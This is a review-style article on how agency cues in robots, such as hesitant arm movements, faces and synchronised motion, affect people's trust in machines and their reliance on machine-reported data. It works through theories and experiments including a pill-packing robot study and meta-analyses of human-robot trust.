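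There are reasons to doubt that beliefs matter so little. Schechtman found that people given the same scripted conversation behaved much more socially if they thought they were talking to a person. Some later attempts to repeat the theory's early findings have failed. Jackson and Williams describe a contrary theory by Levin and colleagues, in which people's first impulse is to separate humans sharply from machines, and they begin to liken the two only on further thought, for instance after a robot does something unexpected. Some of the early evidence may also be explainable without the original theory. Nass and Moon report that people thought a "specialist" television set provided better content than a general one, but a viewer can think that a news set is better for news without treating it as a person. Dourish, in a review of *The Media Equation*, a book on the original theory, doubts whether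 results like this support it.

### Competence and blame

Waytz, Heafner and Epley argue in *The Mind in the Machine* (2014) that people trust a machine more when they attribute a mind to it. Something with a mind seems able to control its own actions, and people associate such control with competence. A machine that seems to think and sense should therefore seem better at its job. A driver should trust a car more if it seems to notice the traffic, just as a patient would trust a thoughtful doctor more than a thoughtless one. The same reasoning applies to machines that aren't benign, so they expect a military robot to seem more lethal if it appears to plan.

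One study used a driving simulator to test whether 100 people would trust a machine more if it seemed like an agent. Some drove an ordinary car, some used a self-driving car, and some used the same self-driving car with a woman's name, Iris, and a recorded human voice. The car with the name and voice scored higher than the plain self-driving car on a combined measure of trust, which included people's heart rate and how startled they looked in a staged collision. On the questionnaire alone, the two self-driving cars didn't differ significantly.

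Perceived mind statistically accounted for the differences in trust between the three cars. However, the four questions used to measure it were about how smart the car was and how well it could feel what was happening around it, anticipate events and plan a route. A car needs all of these abilities to drive well, so the questions come close to measuring competence, which makes the link with trust less impressive.

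This argument is only about trust in the source's competence. That trust would extend to the data if the worker thinks that a more capable arm reads labels better. The worker would then probably accept more of the arm's readings across the board, but this effect should shrink or disappear once the worker knows that the arm gets 60% of them right. The effect should also depend on the machine's job. A sales robot that seems to have a mind should seem better at selling, but that gives people little reason to believe what it reports about the product.

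A worker might also accept more readings because the arm seems able to take the blame. In the simulator, people blamed the self-driving cars more than the ordinary car for the collision, although another driver had caused it. Waytz and colleagues point out that people can't hold an object responsible if it has no agency. Lombard and Xu cite a 2004 experiment by Hinds and colleagues in which people felt less responsible for a task when they worked with a human-like robot than with a machine-like one. They take this to mean that people trusted the human-like robot more, but someone can hand over responsibility without thinking that the robot is any good.

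Some invented numbers show how. Say that opening a box takes one minute and a wrong reading that gets through costs the worker five minutes of trouble. If p is the worker's estimate of the chance that a reading is right, accepting it makes sense when

5(1 − p) < 1

which means when p is above 0.8. Now suppose the worker expects the arm to take half the blame. The cost of a mistake falls to 2.5 minutes, and accepting makes sense whenever p is above 0.6. The worker believes each reading exactly as much as before, but now accepts the ones between 0.6 and 0.8 too.

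The worker relies on the data more but trusts the data and its source no more than before. They already accepted the best readings, so the additional ones they accept are all doubtful, and the gap between how often they accept reliable and unreliable readings narrows. The simplest test is to tell workers that they alone will answer for mistakes. If they relied on the data more because they could blame the machine, the effect should disappear.

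A more human-like machine may not attract more blame. People blamed Iris less than the plain self-driving car, and Waytz and colleagues attributed this to Iris seeming more thoughtful. But the collision wasn't the car's fault, so the result doesn't show whom people would blame if the machine made a mistake.

### Motives and moods

Seeming like an agent might make a machine's data less believable if the machine loses the credit that people give to ordinary machines. S. Shyam Sundar and Jinyoung Kim, in *Machine Heuristic* (2019), describe a rule of thumb that machines are more secure and trustworthy than people. They asked 160 people to find a plane ticket through a chat agent, either human or machine, and then to say whether they would give it their credit card number. People were more willing to give it to the machine. According to Penn State's *People more likely to trust machines than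 humans with their private information*, this preference was much stronger among people who believed in the rule of thumb and absent among those who didn't.

Sundar suggests that people trust machines with their information because machines don't gossip or have designs on it. The same reasoning can apply to data, since a machine that wants nothing has no motive to misreport what is in a box. If a robot arm seemed to have a will of its own, the worker would trust it less because it no longer seemed neutral, and would then accept fewer of its readings of every kind.

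How much trust a machine can lose by seeming like an agent depends on the task. *Machine heuristic* (2024), which developed a seven-item scale for the belief, found that people describe machines with six groups of words: expert, efficient, rigid, superfluous, fair and complex. Seeming to have a will threatens a machine's reputation for fairness more than for efficiency. An apparent will should therefore reduce trust more when the arm grades how well the worker packs, where it could play favourites, than when it reads a label.

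People may also be giving machines less extra credit for being machines. In *Normalizing AI*, Jung, Piercy and Spence (2026) showed 233 people a short tweet from either a human journalist or an AI news bot. People who believed more strongly in the objectivity of AI rated the source as more credible and the tweet as more accurate, but whether the source was human or AI made no significant difference overall. A difference appeared only among strong believers, in an analysis the researchers added afterwards. If most people no longer give a machine this extra credit, there is little for it to lose by seeming like an agent.

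People may also suspect that a source with intentions is trying to get them to do something. Garvey, Kim and Duhachek (2022) studied offers from human and AI sales agents. Customers responded better to the AI when an offer was worse than expected, because they didn't think it was being selfish, but they responded better to the human when an offer was better than expected, because they didn't credit the AI with kindness. People saw stronger intentions in the AI when it was made more human-like.

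On this view, apparent intention can make the data more or less believable, depending on whose interests the message serves. When the arm moves a box along smoothly, the line keeps running, which suits the company. When it pauses, someone may have to stop and open the box, which takes up the company's time. A worker who sees intentions in the arm should therefore be more suspicious of the smooth movements, take the pauses more seriously, and open more boxes. So far, the loss of neutrality would lead to the same behavior. The two explanations predict different behavior if the arm belongs to a contractor who charges for every box opened. The pauses would then serve the owner, so a suspicious worker should start to ignore them.

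Whether the machine seems to learn may matter most. In several studies reported in *Artificial Intelligence and Persuasion* (2020), with 1,668 participants in all, people saw artificial agents as having no goals of their own, so they thought about how the agents act instead of why. Messages that fitted this way of thinking were more persuasive, but the effect depended on how much the agent could learn by itself. People may therefore be more likely to ask why a robot arm moves as it does if it visibly adjusts to a worker's corrections than if it always moves the same way.

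The worker may also suspect the people responsible for the arm. Sundar warns that whoever runs a machine can exploit people's trust in it. Sundar and Nass (2000), in *Source orientation in human-computer interaction*, asked whether computer users respond to the machine or to an unseen programmer. A worker who is thinking about the company will be just as suspicious whether or not the camera head turns.

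An arm that seems able to feel could lose trust for a different reason. People read labels less carefully when they are tired or annoyed, and the worker may wonder whether the arm does too. If so, the worker would see the arm as inconsistent and attribute some of its pauses to mood. The worker would then learn less about the data from the pauses, and reliance would track reliability less closely. This argument is less developed than the others. One could test it by making one arm flinch when bumped and another sort its boxes in advance. If the argument is right, only the flinching arm should lose trust. Waytz and colleagues count both thinking and feeling as parts of a mind, so they give no reason to expect a loss from either.

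### Track record and readability

A machine's appearance may stop affecting people's trust once they have seen how well it performs. In *Experimental Investigation of Trust in Anthropomorphic Agents as Task Partners* (Maehigashi, Tsumura and Yamada, 2022), people solved arithmetic problems or identified emotions in photographs of faces after seeing an answer from an AI, a person or a social robot. The partner gave 12 right answers, then 12 wrong ones, then 12 right ones. People trusted the AI more than the person before the arithmetic task and during the first 12 problems of either task. Once the errors began, levels of trust no longer differed significantly between partners, although the size of the initial drop did.

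Maehigashi and colleagues also suggest that human-like features could help people calibrate their trust. People expect machines to be perfect, so they trust them too much at first and too little after an error. They are more forgiving of other people, and might be somewhat more forgiving of a robot with a human-like body too. In that case, people would trust a human-like arm less at first but keep more of that trust after it made a mistake. The evidence is weak. Trust in the robot fell between trust in the AI and trust in the person, but the only significant differences were between the AI and the person. Participants also saw only a picture of their partner.

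People can judge a machine by its track record instead of its appearance only if they know when it was wrong. Most people can check a sum, but the worker can check a box only by opening it, and in the example from the first section the worker leaves 120 of the 200 boxes closed. A worker who trusts the arm because it looks attentive may open even fewer, and so have less chance to find out when the arm is wrong.

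Seeming like an agent may also have no effect because content may matter more than its source. *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* (Dolan, 2025) describes a study in which a chatbot weakened people's belief in conspiracy theories whether they took it for a machine or a person. In Tech Policy Press' *Can ChatGPT Change Your Mind?*, researchers likewise say they found little evidence that ChatGPT persuaded people because of its identity as a source. But people can weigh a chatbot's arguments on their merits, while the packing arm indicates only that the box holds gloves and how certain that identification is. With so little content to assess, the worker has more reason to judge the data by its source.

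Finally, an agency cue may change reliance only because it makes the display harder or easier to read. In the earlier example, the worker accepts 80 of the 100 smooth boxes and 40 of the 100 paused ones. Suppose the turning head is distracting, and the worker mistakes a quarter of the smooth movements for pauses and a quarter of the pauses for smooth movements. The worker then accepts

- 0.75 × 80 + 0.25 × 40 = 70 smooth boxes
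- 0.25 × 80 + 0.75 × 40 = 50 paused boxes

The difference has halved from 40 to 20, and the number of wrong readings accepted has risen from 40 to 44, although the worker's opinion of the arm hasn't changed. The difference could also grow. If the head turned towards a smudged label during the pause, the worker could see the reason for the pause and would less often mistake it for a sticking joint.

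This explanation concerns trust in the display, and it predicts a change in how well that trust is calibrated. A designer could test it by replacing the turning head with a small lamp that points to the smudged label. If the lamp helps just as much, the benefit came from clarity rather than from seeming like an agent.

### Predictions

Several of these explanations could be true at once. A turning head might make the arm seem both more capable and less neutral, and the two effects could cancel out. The table shows what each explanation predicts when a machine gains an agency cue, and a result that would distinguish it from the others.

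| Explanation | What the person trusts differently | Effect on reliance | Distinguishing result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social rules | Source and data | General rise | Survives an explanation of how the cue works |
| Competence | Source's ability, then data | General rise | Shrinks once people know the accuracy |
| Blame | Neither | Rise, mostly for doubtful readings | Disappears if the person alone must answer for mistakes |
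| Lost neutrality | Source's objectivity, then data | General fall | Largest among people who think machines objective |
| Suspicion | Source's motives, then data | Depends on the message | Reverses when the owner's interests do |
| Moods | Source's consistency, then data | Worse calibration | Follows signs of feeling, but not of planning |
| Track record | Source, at first | Early change that fades | Lasts if people never learn of errors |
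| Readability | Display | Better or worse calibration | A lamp works as well as a turning head |

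## Do people rely on data more when a robot shows it through movement?

People relied on data more when a robot showed it through movement in the closest experiment so far, the pill-packing experiment by Schömbs and colleagues. They approved more packages of pills when a robot arm showed its confidence by hesitating than when it used a screen. It's much less clear that they did so because the hesitating arm seemed more like an agent.

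### Packing pills with a robot arm

The 36 participants, most of them young adults, worked beside a robot arm at a mock packing station. They heard that a mishap at a factory might have spoiled some of the pills. For each package, the arm picked up a box of suspect pills, showed a confidence level that the pills were fine, and put the box in the package. The participant added a second box known to be safe, then put the package on either the pile to ship or the pile for more testing.

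Half the participants judged the arm's confidence from its movement. The less confident the arm was, the longer it hovered above a box before picking it up, and the more slowly it carried the box to the package. The other half saw an icon array, a picture doctors often use to explain risks, on a phone clipped to the end of the arm. The array had 100 pill boxes, and the number of bright ones gave the arm's confidence as a percentage, with no figure written beside it.

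Each person packed three batches of ten boxes, in varying order. The arm's confidence was 100% for every box in one batch, 90–99% for most boxes in the high-confidence batch, and 15–25% for most boxes in the low-confidence batch. In the high- and low-confidence batches, the fourth and seventh boxes had values from the opposite range. The researchers drew the values at random, so no box had a correct answer to check the arm against.

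### Turning confidence into seconds

The timing follows the same idea as Hough and Schlangen's simple robot, with longer delays because the arm is bigger. Schömbs and colleagues list the times for seven levels of confidence, and all seven fit two formulas. If c is the confidence, between 0 and 1, then

waiting time = 6(1 − c) seconds

travel time = 5 + 5(1 − c) seconds

At 92% confidence, for example, 1 − c is 0.08. The arm hovers for 6 × 0.08 = 0.48 seconds and then takes 5 + 5 × 0.08 = 5.4 seconds to carry the box.

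Adding the two formulas gives a total of 5 + 11(1 − c) seconds, so each percentage point of lost confidence costs 0.11 seconds.

| Confidence | Wait (s) | Travel (s) | Total (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16% | 5.04 | 9.20 | 14.24 |
| 23% | 4.62 | 8.85 | 13.47 |
| 90% | 0.60 | 5.50 | 6.10 |
| 95% | 0.30 | 5.25 | 5.55 |
| 100% | 0 | 5.00 | 5.00 |

A box at 16% takes nearly three times as long as a box at 100%, which is easy to notice. But the difference between 90% and 95% is only about half a second, split between the wait and the journey. On the icon array, the same difference is five more bright boxes, which a careful person could count.

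Before the main experiment, the researchers tested how well people could read the displays. Sixty people watched video clips online and sorted the arm's confidence into categories. Each person saw one of six designs, including a bar chart, a gauge and versions of the movement that changed only the wait or only the travel time. The table shows how often people chose the right category for the two designs used in the main experiment, averaged over three clips at each level.

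| Confidence shown | Icon array | Wait and travel time |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 77% | 50% |
| 91–98% | 77% | 53% |
| 16–23% | 83% | 97% |
| All clips | 79% | 67% |

Movement was the better display for low confidence. But when the arm's confidence was full or almost full, viewers were right only about half the time, no better than if they had ruled out low confidence and guessed between the other two categories. These percentages are imprecise because each design had roughly ten viewers, and someone who works beside the arm for ten boxes in a row has more to compare than someone watching clips. Still, the timing rule alone would probably make it hard for people to tell 95% from 100%.

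### What people did with the packages

The movement group shipped an average of 7.0 packages out of 10 and the screen group 4.7, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.002). Both groups paid attention to the arm's confidence. Across the two groups, participants shipped an average of 8.4 packages out of 10 in the 100% batch, 7.2 in the high-confidence batch and 1.9 in the low-confidence batch.

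When the arm was 100% confident every time, 12 of the 18 people in the movement group shipped all ten packages, compared with 7 of the 18 in the screen group. Six people in the screen group changed their minds during this batch and moved a package from one pile to the other, while nobody in the movement group did. The changes of mind are the stronger evidence, because a gap at least that large would occur only about 2% of the time if the display made no difference, compared with 18% for the gap in shipping all ten (Fisher's exact test). However, the groups differed like this in only one of the three batches. In the other two, no more than four people in either group changed their minds.

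The questionnaires didn't show a similar difference. People marked how far they trusted the robot on a slider, and the groups' ratings didn't differ significantly (p = 0.109). Neither did their ratings of how well the robot performed or how well they felt they understood it. With 18 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference in trust. But with questionnaires alone, the researchers would have concluded that the display didn't matter.

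*Dance2Hesitate* (2026), a dataset of hesitant robot movements taught by dancers, describes research of this kind as showing that such displays can affect both decisions and how transparent a robot seems. The transparency result is narrower than this description suggests. People said they understood the robot better in the high-confidence batch than in the low-confidence one, but whether they saw movement or a screen made no significant difference.

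After each batch, participants also estimated the arm's average confidence. The true averages in the table are approximate and account for the two boxes from the opposite range.

| Batch | True average | Screen group's estimate | Movement group's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low confidence | 35% | 48% | 54% |
| High confidence | 80% | 73% | 80% |
| 100% confidence | 100% | 76% | 88% |

The movement group gave higher estimates for all three batches. If they thought the arm was more confident, they had a reason to ship more packages even if they trusted it no more than the screen group did. But the researchers asked for the robot's average *uncertainty* and treated the answers as estimates of its confidence. Someone who took the question literally would have entered 0 for the 100% batch. If four of the 18 people in the screen group did that and the rest entered 100, the group's average would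 be 78%, close to the actual result. The answers in that group also varied widely, as they would if people had read the question in different ways. So the estimates are weak evidence of what either group believed.

### Thresholds and overconfidence

People's explanations of their choices suggest why the groups behaved differently. Most people in the screen group said they had set a personal threshold, usually between 90% and 95%, and sent anything below it for testing. Some adjusted their threshold, including one person who started moving the 90% boxes to the shipping pile after seeing others at about 20%. People in the movement group noticed the waits and mostly understood them, but they described the arm as either confident or not confident and didn't mention thresholds.

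This difference could account for much of the gap in shipping. The table shows how many packages a person would ship by following each of three simple rules perfectly. The middle row assumes that about half of the values between 90% and 99% were at least 95%.

| Rule | 100% batch | High-confidence batch | Low-confidence batch | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ship only at 100% | 10 | 0 | 0 | 3.3 |
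| Ship at 95% or more | 10 | about 4 | about 1 | about 5.0 |
| Ship whenever the arm seems confident | 10 | 8 | 2 | 6.7 |

The screen group's average of 4.7 is close to the middle row, and the movement group's 7.0 is close to the last row. So the two groups could have ended up this far apart even if they trusted the arm equally, because only one group could see the difference between 92% and 97%. The rules don't fit perfectly, though, because they predict that everyone ships everything in the 100% batch, but people shipped only 8.4 out of 10.

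Part of the reason is that several people in the screen group didn't believe a robot that was always certain. After seeing a picture of total certainty ten times in a row, they called the robot overconfident or suspected something had gone wrong with it. One wanted the results to vary as proof that it was really working. Only a few people in the movement group had this reaction. As Schömbs and colleagues point out, a fully confident arm doesn't wait or slow down, so these participants saw it moving normally. It also moved as it had in the video they watched beforehand, which showed the arm at 100% confidence.

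This makes the movement group's behaviour in the 100% batch hard to interpret. They may have accepted the arm's certainty, or not thought about it at all because nothing drew their attention to it. A worker who watches an arm move smoothly all morning might stop treating its movement as data.

### Did the arm's agency make the difference?

The experiment wasn't designed to answer this. Both groups worked with the same robot, which moved by itself and handled the boxes in front of them. The screen was attached to the arm, and people seem to have seen it as part of the robot. So if people saw the robot as an agent, they probably did so in both groups. The robot's hesitation may have strengthened that impression, but the researchers didn't measure perceived agency.

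Some comments from the movement group do sound like responses to an agent. One person assumed the arm wouldn't have packed a box it had no confidence in, which treats packing as a sign of approval. Another wrote, "I gave up my decision making capability to the robot's confidence." This fits the idea from the previous section that people rely more on a machine that seems able to take responsibility. But someone in the screen group also wanted the robot to say which packages to ship, and the researchers don't report how many people in each group felt this way.

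Knowing which extra packages people shipped would help explain why they shipped more. If people trusted a hesitating arm more in general, they should have shipped more packages of every kind, including the doubtful ones. If they only had trouble reading small delays, the extra packages should mostly be those between 90% and 99%. If the screen made people suspicious of perfection, shipments from the 100% batch should differ between the arm and the screen.

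Schömbs and colleagues report a test of the interaction between display and confidence level for trust, where it was not significant, but not for shipping. That test would show whether the gap in shipping between the groups changed from batch to batch. Without it, the published results can't show whether movement raised reliance at every confidence level or changed how closely reliance followed the arm's confidence.

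People shipped an average of 1.9 packages from the low-confidence batch, which contained two high-confidence boxes. The simplest explanation is that they mostly shipped those two and sent the rest for testing. If so, the movement group is unlikely to have shipped many doubtful packages, though an average can hide differences between people. On balance, the coarseness of the movement and the screen group's suspicion explain the results better than a general rise in trust.

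In a real factory, shipping two more packages out of ten could be a small risk or a disaster, depending on which packages they were. If an arm's confidence is accurate, about one in 20 packages it rates between 90% and 99% is bad, compared with about four in five it rates between 15% and 25%.

The experiment also can't show whether the movement group relied on the arm too much. Participants never found out whether a box was good, so they couldn't learn how reliable the arm was. The researchers counted shipping as correct only at 100% confidence, because bad pills could hurt someone. A perfect participant would then have shipped an average of 3.3 boxes out of 10. Both groups shipped too many, and the movement group shipped more than the screen group. But participants faced no penalty for testing. If each test were expensive, shipping a box at 98% confidence might be sensible, and the screen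 group's caution would look wasteful.

Showing the same delays on a plain screen could separate the effect of the arm's agency from that of its timing. A progress bar could take 5 + 11(1 − c) seconds to fill while the arm moved at a constant speed out of sight. If people shipped as many packages with the bar as with the hesitating arm, the cause would be the slow, imprecise signal. Fewer shipments with the bar would mean that something about the arm mattered, and a questionnaire on perceived agency could help identify what.

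### Body language, lights and words

Other robot experiments have compared movement with more ways of showing information, though none tested whether people would act on a doubtful reading. In *Do Robots Need Body Language?*, Cohen, Bharath and colleagues (2026) asked 210 people online to predict what a four-legged robot would do next. Each person watched ten short clips of the robot at a crosswalk, turning, passing someone or starting to move. In some clips, the robot leaned, crouched or moved a limb to signal its next action. In others, it used lights, written words or a voice, or gave no signal.

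| Signal | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| None | about 14% |
| Body movement | about 44% |
| Lights | about 58% |
| Voice | about 82% |
| Text | about 88% |

People who saw no signal did no better than guessing among the six possible answers. People who saw the body movements were right three times as often but were slightly less confident, averaging about 4.2 on a seven-point scale instead of 4.7. The lower confidence may be an improvement, because people with no signal were fairly sure of predictions that were nearly always wrong.

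The participants also rated how much they would trust the robot to move safely around people. Those ratings didn't differ significantly between signals, and they were no better with body movement than with no signal. As in the pill-packing experiment, movement affected what people did with the information but didn't clearly affect how much they said they trusted the robot.

Cohen and colleagues also tested contradictory signals, such as a robot leaning left while a sign indicated a right turn. These contradictions lowered people's confidence more than contradictions between two explicit signals, such as text and voice. So if the packing arm hesitates because of a sticking joint while a screen shows 95%, a worker may well doubt the screen.

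The robot in these clips was showing its own next move, and its information about that was presumably correct. A packing arm shows its estimate of what is in a box, which can be wrong even when the movement conveys it clearly. The results are therefore better evidence about how well people can read movement than about whether they should believe what it shows.

### A robot waiter

In *One Soy Latte for Daniel*, Hong, Tian and colleagues (2024) varied a robot's movement and its screen separately, so we can see what each contributes. Thirty students sat in groups of three while a wheeled robot brought each group three identical paper cups. A letter written inside each cup, at the bottom, showed which customer it was for. The robot stopped either at one place for the whole table or beside each customer in turn, and it either displayed a picture of the orders or didn't.

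| Robot's behaviour | Right cup at first try | Trust (1–5) | Animacy (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One stop, no picture | 37% | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| Personal stops, no picture | 33% | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| One stop, picture | 57% | 3.3 | 2.7 |
| Personal stops, picture | 87% | 3.8 | 3.2 |

Personal stops showed whose turn it was, but people needed the picture to know which of the three cups to take. With personal stops but no picture, they chose correctly about a third of the time, which is no better than chance. With the picture, personal stops raised accuracy from 57% to 87%.

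Personal stops had a significant effect on both trust and animacy, meaning how alive the robot seemed. Nearly all of the rise came when the robot also displayed the picture, which is exactly when the stops helped people get the right cup. People may therefore have trusted the robot more because it was useful, rather than because its movement made it seem more like an agent. The statistics also appear to treat repeated answers from the same 30 people as if they came from different people, which makes small differences look more certain than they are.

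The picture affected trust more than the movement did, but it didn't make the robot seem more alive when the robot stopped in one place. This result fits better with the idea that trust depends on whether people can understand the robot than with the idea that it depends mainly on how much agency they see in it.

### Driving around a forbidden area

A robot can also show the information it has by acting on it. In *Effects of Interfaces on Human-Robot Trust* (Hudspeth, Balali and colleagues, 2021), 30 people worked with a robot that was supposed to stay out of part of a room. They saw the area marked with plastic cones, on a map, or with virtual cones in a phone's camera view. Some then got feedback in the same style. With the plastic cones, the robot drove around the room for about 12 seconds, avoiding the area. With the map, the area turned red, and on the phone, a virtual fence appeared.

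The researchers asked people whether the robot would recognise and avoid the forbidden area, and watched where they put breakable objects. Someone who trusts the robot can put a fragile object close to the edge of the area instead of keeping it well inside.

On the questionnaire, watching the robot drive raised average trust from 4.1 to 4.5 out of 5, while seeing the area on a map lowered it from 4.4 to 4.1. But of the 11 behavioural measures, six showed less trust after the drive, four showed about the same and one showed more. For example, when people marked out their own area around a rickety table, those who had watched the robot drive left about 34 cm between the table and the edge of the area, compared with 24 cm for those who hadn't.

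Hudspeth and colleagues suggest that people start with high expectations of a robot and unconsciously lower them when they see it move. Watching the robot drive shows people what it knows about the area, but also how clumsily it turns, which they can't see from a red patch on a map. A person could reasonably believe that the robot knows where the area is and still move a vase further from the edge.

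Driving looks better in a direct comparison with the map. Cones with a drive did better than a map with a red patch on nine of 14 measures of trust and worse on three. But the two conditions also differed in whether people placed real cones, which may have raised trust by itself. When participants could choose any kind of feedback, 73% preferred the drive. The pattern is only suggestive, because each condition had just five people for a given task and few of the differences were statistically significant.

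Still, the driving-robot study is a useful contrast with the pill-packing experiment, where movement went with more reliance and no significant change in stated trust. In the driving-robot study, movement went with higher stated trust and, if anything, less reliance. The results likely differ because the driving robot showed people how well it could do its job, while the packing arm showed only how confident it was.

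### Showing health risks on a robot's face

A human-like face might seem the best test of agency because it is a much stronger cue than a pause. In *I can feel the risks by looking at the robot face* (Schömbs, Goncalves and Johal, 2025), 28 people moved a slider to change a level of air pollution or cholesterol and watched a robot head react. As pollution rose, the robot's smile turned into a frown and it put on heavier masks. High cholesterol made it look tired, with dark circles under its eyes.

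After seeing the robot, people rated the hazards as riskier and more severe than before, and they felt more worried about them. But everyone saw the robot, so there is no comparison with a chart or a leaflet. People first rated the hazards after reading a short description, then spent about seven minutes exploring each one. They might have become just as worried after spending that long on a good website.

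The researchers also didn't measure trust in the data. All the participants correctly understood which levels were dangerous, and most seemed to accept the information, but a few were wary. One wondered whether the robot was showing real information (the levels were simulated). Another thought the robot could represent other people but had no mind of its own. A face may therefore make data more upsetting without making people think the machine has a mind, and people can be upset by a number without being sure it's right.

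A face also brings meanings that the designer may not want. In a design workshop described in *FaceVis* (Schömbs, Pan and colleagues, 2024), an expert noticed that if a robot's face used battery colours to show health, the green that means "fully charged" on a battery would make the face look disgusted.

### Charts that move

Moving charts on an ordinary screen offer a rough way to separate the effect of motion from that of agency, because few people would see a line chart as an agent. The separation is incomplete, since *FaceVis* cites research in which people interpreted bouncing or swaying charts as joyful. But a chart has no camera, can't pick anything up and doesn't share a workbench with anyone, so if motion alone made data more believable, people should find data more believable in moving charts than in still ones.

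The evidence is mixed even on whether motion helps people read data. *Effectiveness of Animation in Trend Visualization* compared animated charts of trends with two kinds of static display. When someone was presenting the data, animation was fastest and people found it exciting, but they made many errors. When people analysed the data themselves, both static displays were faster than animation, and one of them, a set of small charts side by side, was also more accurate. More recently, Esmaeili et al. (2022) compared ways of showing numbers through motion with static ones and found promising results for motion. *Design guidelines for animation* (2026) reviews 40 animated charts and bases its advice on how much movement people can follow at once.

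People may also feel surer of what they learn from animation than they should. *Motion-based visual encoding can improve performance on perceptual tasks* (2024) summarises earlier findings that people prefer animated charts and tend to be more confident when learning from them, but often don't perform better. So people might rely too much on a moving display even if they didn't see it as an agent. But Cohen and colleagues found the opposite with their four-legged robot, whose movements made people more accurate but less confident. Perhaps an animated chart feels easy to follow because its axes and labels show what the motion means, while people have to work out for themselves what a robot's leaning means.

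Some moving charts are designed to show uncertainty. A hypothetical outcome plot shows possible results one at a time, so a very uncertain forecast jumps around a lot. *Correcting Misperceptions at a Glance* (2025) describes these plots and reports on an earlier study of trust in election forecasts over time. In that study, two formats that don't need to move fostered the most trust: written summaries and quantile dotplots, which show the chances of different results as stacks of dots.

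The way a display expresses uncertainty doesn't always change what people do. *From Delays to Densities* (2024) compared speech, text and charts that expressed uncertainty with varying precision. Hedged wording had some effect on trust, and fuzzier charts were associated with more cautious decisions, but neither result was consistent. The researchers tested only realistic differences and acknowledge that more extreme ones might have had a clearer effect. The packing arm's longest waits, about five seconds, were fairly extreme by comparison, which may be one reason people in the pill-packing experiment responded so clearly.

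People also judge charts by things unrelated to motion. In *Trustworthy by Design*, McKinley, Pandey and Ottley (2025) had 40 people rank static charts by how trustworthy they looked and explain why. Participants often mentioned clarity, familiarity, an attractive design and a credible source, but disagreed about which mattered most. In *Communicating data*, Li, Brossard and colleagues ran an experiment with 517 people, varying a chart's format, its source and whether it was interactive. Participants tended to judge the data by the trust they already had and by cues such as who had supplied it.

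### Showing where a reading came from

A display can also earn trust by showing how someone arrived at a number. *Narrative visualizations* (Fansher, Walls and colleagues, 2025) tested this just before Thanksgiving in 2020 with 532 people who planned to eat with others from outside their household. One group saw a single bar chart showing a 40% risk of infection at a dinner for ten. Another saw a series of pictures that built up to the same number.

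The bar chart lowered people's concern about catching COVID-19 by about 5 points on a scale from 0 to 100, possibly because the figure seemed too high to believe. The step-by-step version didn't produce this drop. The difference between the two groups, about 5.5 points, wasn't significant under the strict threshold the researchers had set because they were running many tests. In a second experiment, the step-by-step version increased trust in the data by making people feel that they understood it. However, the first experiment found no significant difference in people's holiday plans, so greater concern didn't visibly change behaviour.

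Nothing in these pictures moved by itself or looked like an agent. A robot's movement might raise trust for the same reason if it shows how the robot reached a reading. A camera that turns towards a smudged label, as in the previous section, could do this, but a plain pause can't.

Bector and colleagues have designed separate movements for hesitating and for taking a closer look. They describe an uncertain robot arm with two numbers instead of one, both ranging from −1 to 1. Commitment is how far the arm moves towards its target or away from it, and vigilance is how much of its movement goes into checking and gathering information. A confident arm has high commitment and low vigilance. A curious arm is high on both, so it approaches while looking around. A hesitant arm is near zero on both and wavers, while a fearful one backs off but keeps watching.

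In a video study by Bector and colleagues, the state viewers chose most often was always the one the researchers intended. So people can tell an arm that is investigating from one that is stuck, at least when they choose from a list. A worker might reasonably trust a reading more after seeing the arm take a second look, if the second look improves the reading. If a designer adds the same movement only for show, the worker will feel they understand more, but the data will be no better. The researchers tested whether viewers recognised the states and how intense the states seemed, but not whether seeing them would make anyone rely on the arm's readings.

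## Which features of a robot raise or lower trust in it?

How well a robot does its job probably affects people's trust in it more than how it looks or moves. But few studies compare the two directly, and most of those asked how far people trusted the robot rather than whether they believed its data.

### Performance and appearance

The usual source for this ranking is *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Affecting Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (Hancock, Billings and colleagues, 2011), which averages results across studies. It collected 29 studies from 1996 to 2010. Ten had usable correlations with trust, and 11 had usable differences between experimental groups. The table gives these differences as d, the gap between two groups' average trust divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much trust varies from person to person.

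| What varied | Correlation with trust (studies) | Experimental effect, d (studies) |
|---|---|---|
| Robot's performance | 0.34 (5) | 0.71 (2) |
| Robot's attributes | 0.03 (5) | 0.47 (8) |
| Environment | 0.11 (4) | 0.47 (5) |
| The person | 0.09 (7) | −0.02 (2) |

Performance includes reliability, failures and false alarms. Attributes are the robot's other features, such as its personality, how human it looks and how close it is to the person.

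A d of 0.71 means that if we picked one person at random from each group, the one with the better-performing robot would trust it more about 69% of the time, compared with 50% if performance had no effect. For the robot's attributes, the figure is about 63%. Performance had only a slightly larger effect than attributes in experiments, and the estimate for performance comes from just two studies.

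The correlations show a much wider gap, but they don't establish causation. People who already trust a robot may rate its performance more favorably. The five performance correlations also differed greatly from one another, and chance accounted for only about 3% of that variation, so something else, perhaps the task or the consequences of an error, must change how much performance matters. Hancock and colleagues had too few studies to identify it.

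The figure for attributes also reflects more than appearance, because several of the pooled papers compared a robot in the room with one on a screen, which is a much bigger change than adding a face.

The later *A Meta-Analysis on the Effectiveness of Anthropomorphism in Human-Robot Interaction* (2021), by Eileen Roesler, Dietrich Manzey and Linda Onnasch, looked only at human-like design, pooling 187 effects from 78 studies with about 6,000 participants. Overall, human-like design had a medium-sized positive effect across outcomes that included people's perceptions, attitudes and behaviour. However, it had no positive effect on how safe people felt, how much empathy they had or how well they did the task. The robot's job made an important difference, as human-like design consistently helped with social robots but not in other fields.

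Which part of the design is human-like may also matter. Roesler (2023), in *Anthropomorphic framing and failure comprehensibility influence different facets of trust*, notes that the meta-analysis found no significant effect when only the context was human-like, for example when researchers gave the robot a name and a character. Few studies had tested this, though.

A packing arm isn't a social robot, so neither meta-analysis gives its designer much reason to add a face before improving the camera.

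### Moving in time with a person

Of the three criteria of agency from the first section, interactivity has the most direct evidence. When people walk or talk together, their movements tend to synchronize, and earlier research had linked this to trust. *In Sync* (Bartkowski, Nowak and colleagues, 2023) tested whether the same would happen with a robot that looked nothing like a person.

The robot was a flexible one-metre rod on a stand. Each of the 51 participants spent three minutes alone with it, wearing a motion sensor on their back. For a third of them, the rod bent when they did, after a slight delay and in a direction ten degrees off from theirs. For another third, it swung regularly from side to side. For the rest, it moved at random, about as far and as often as it did for the first group.

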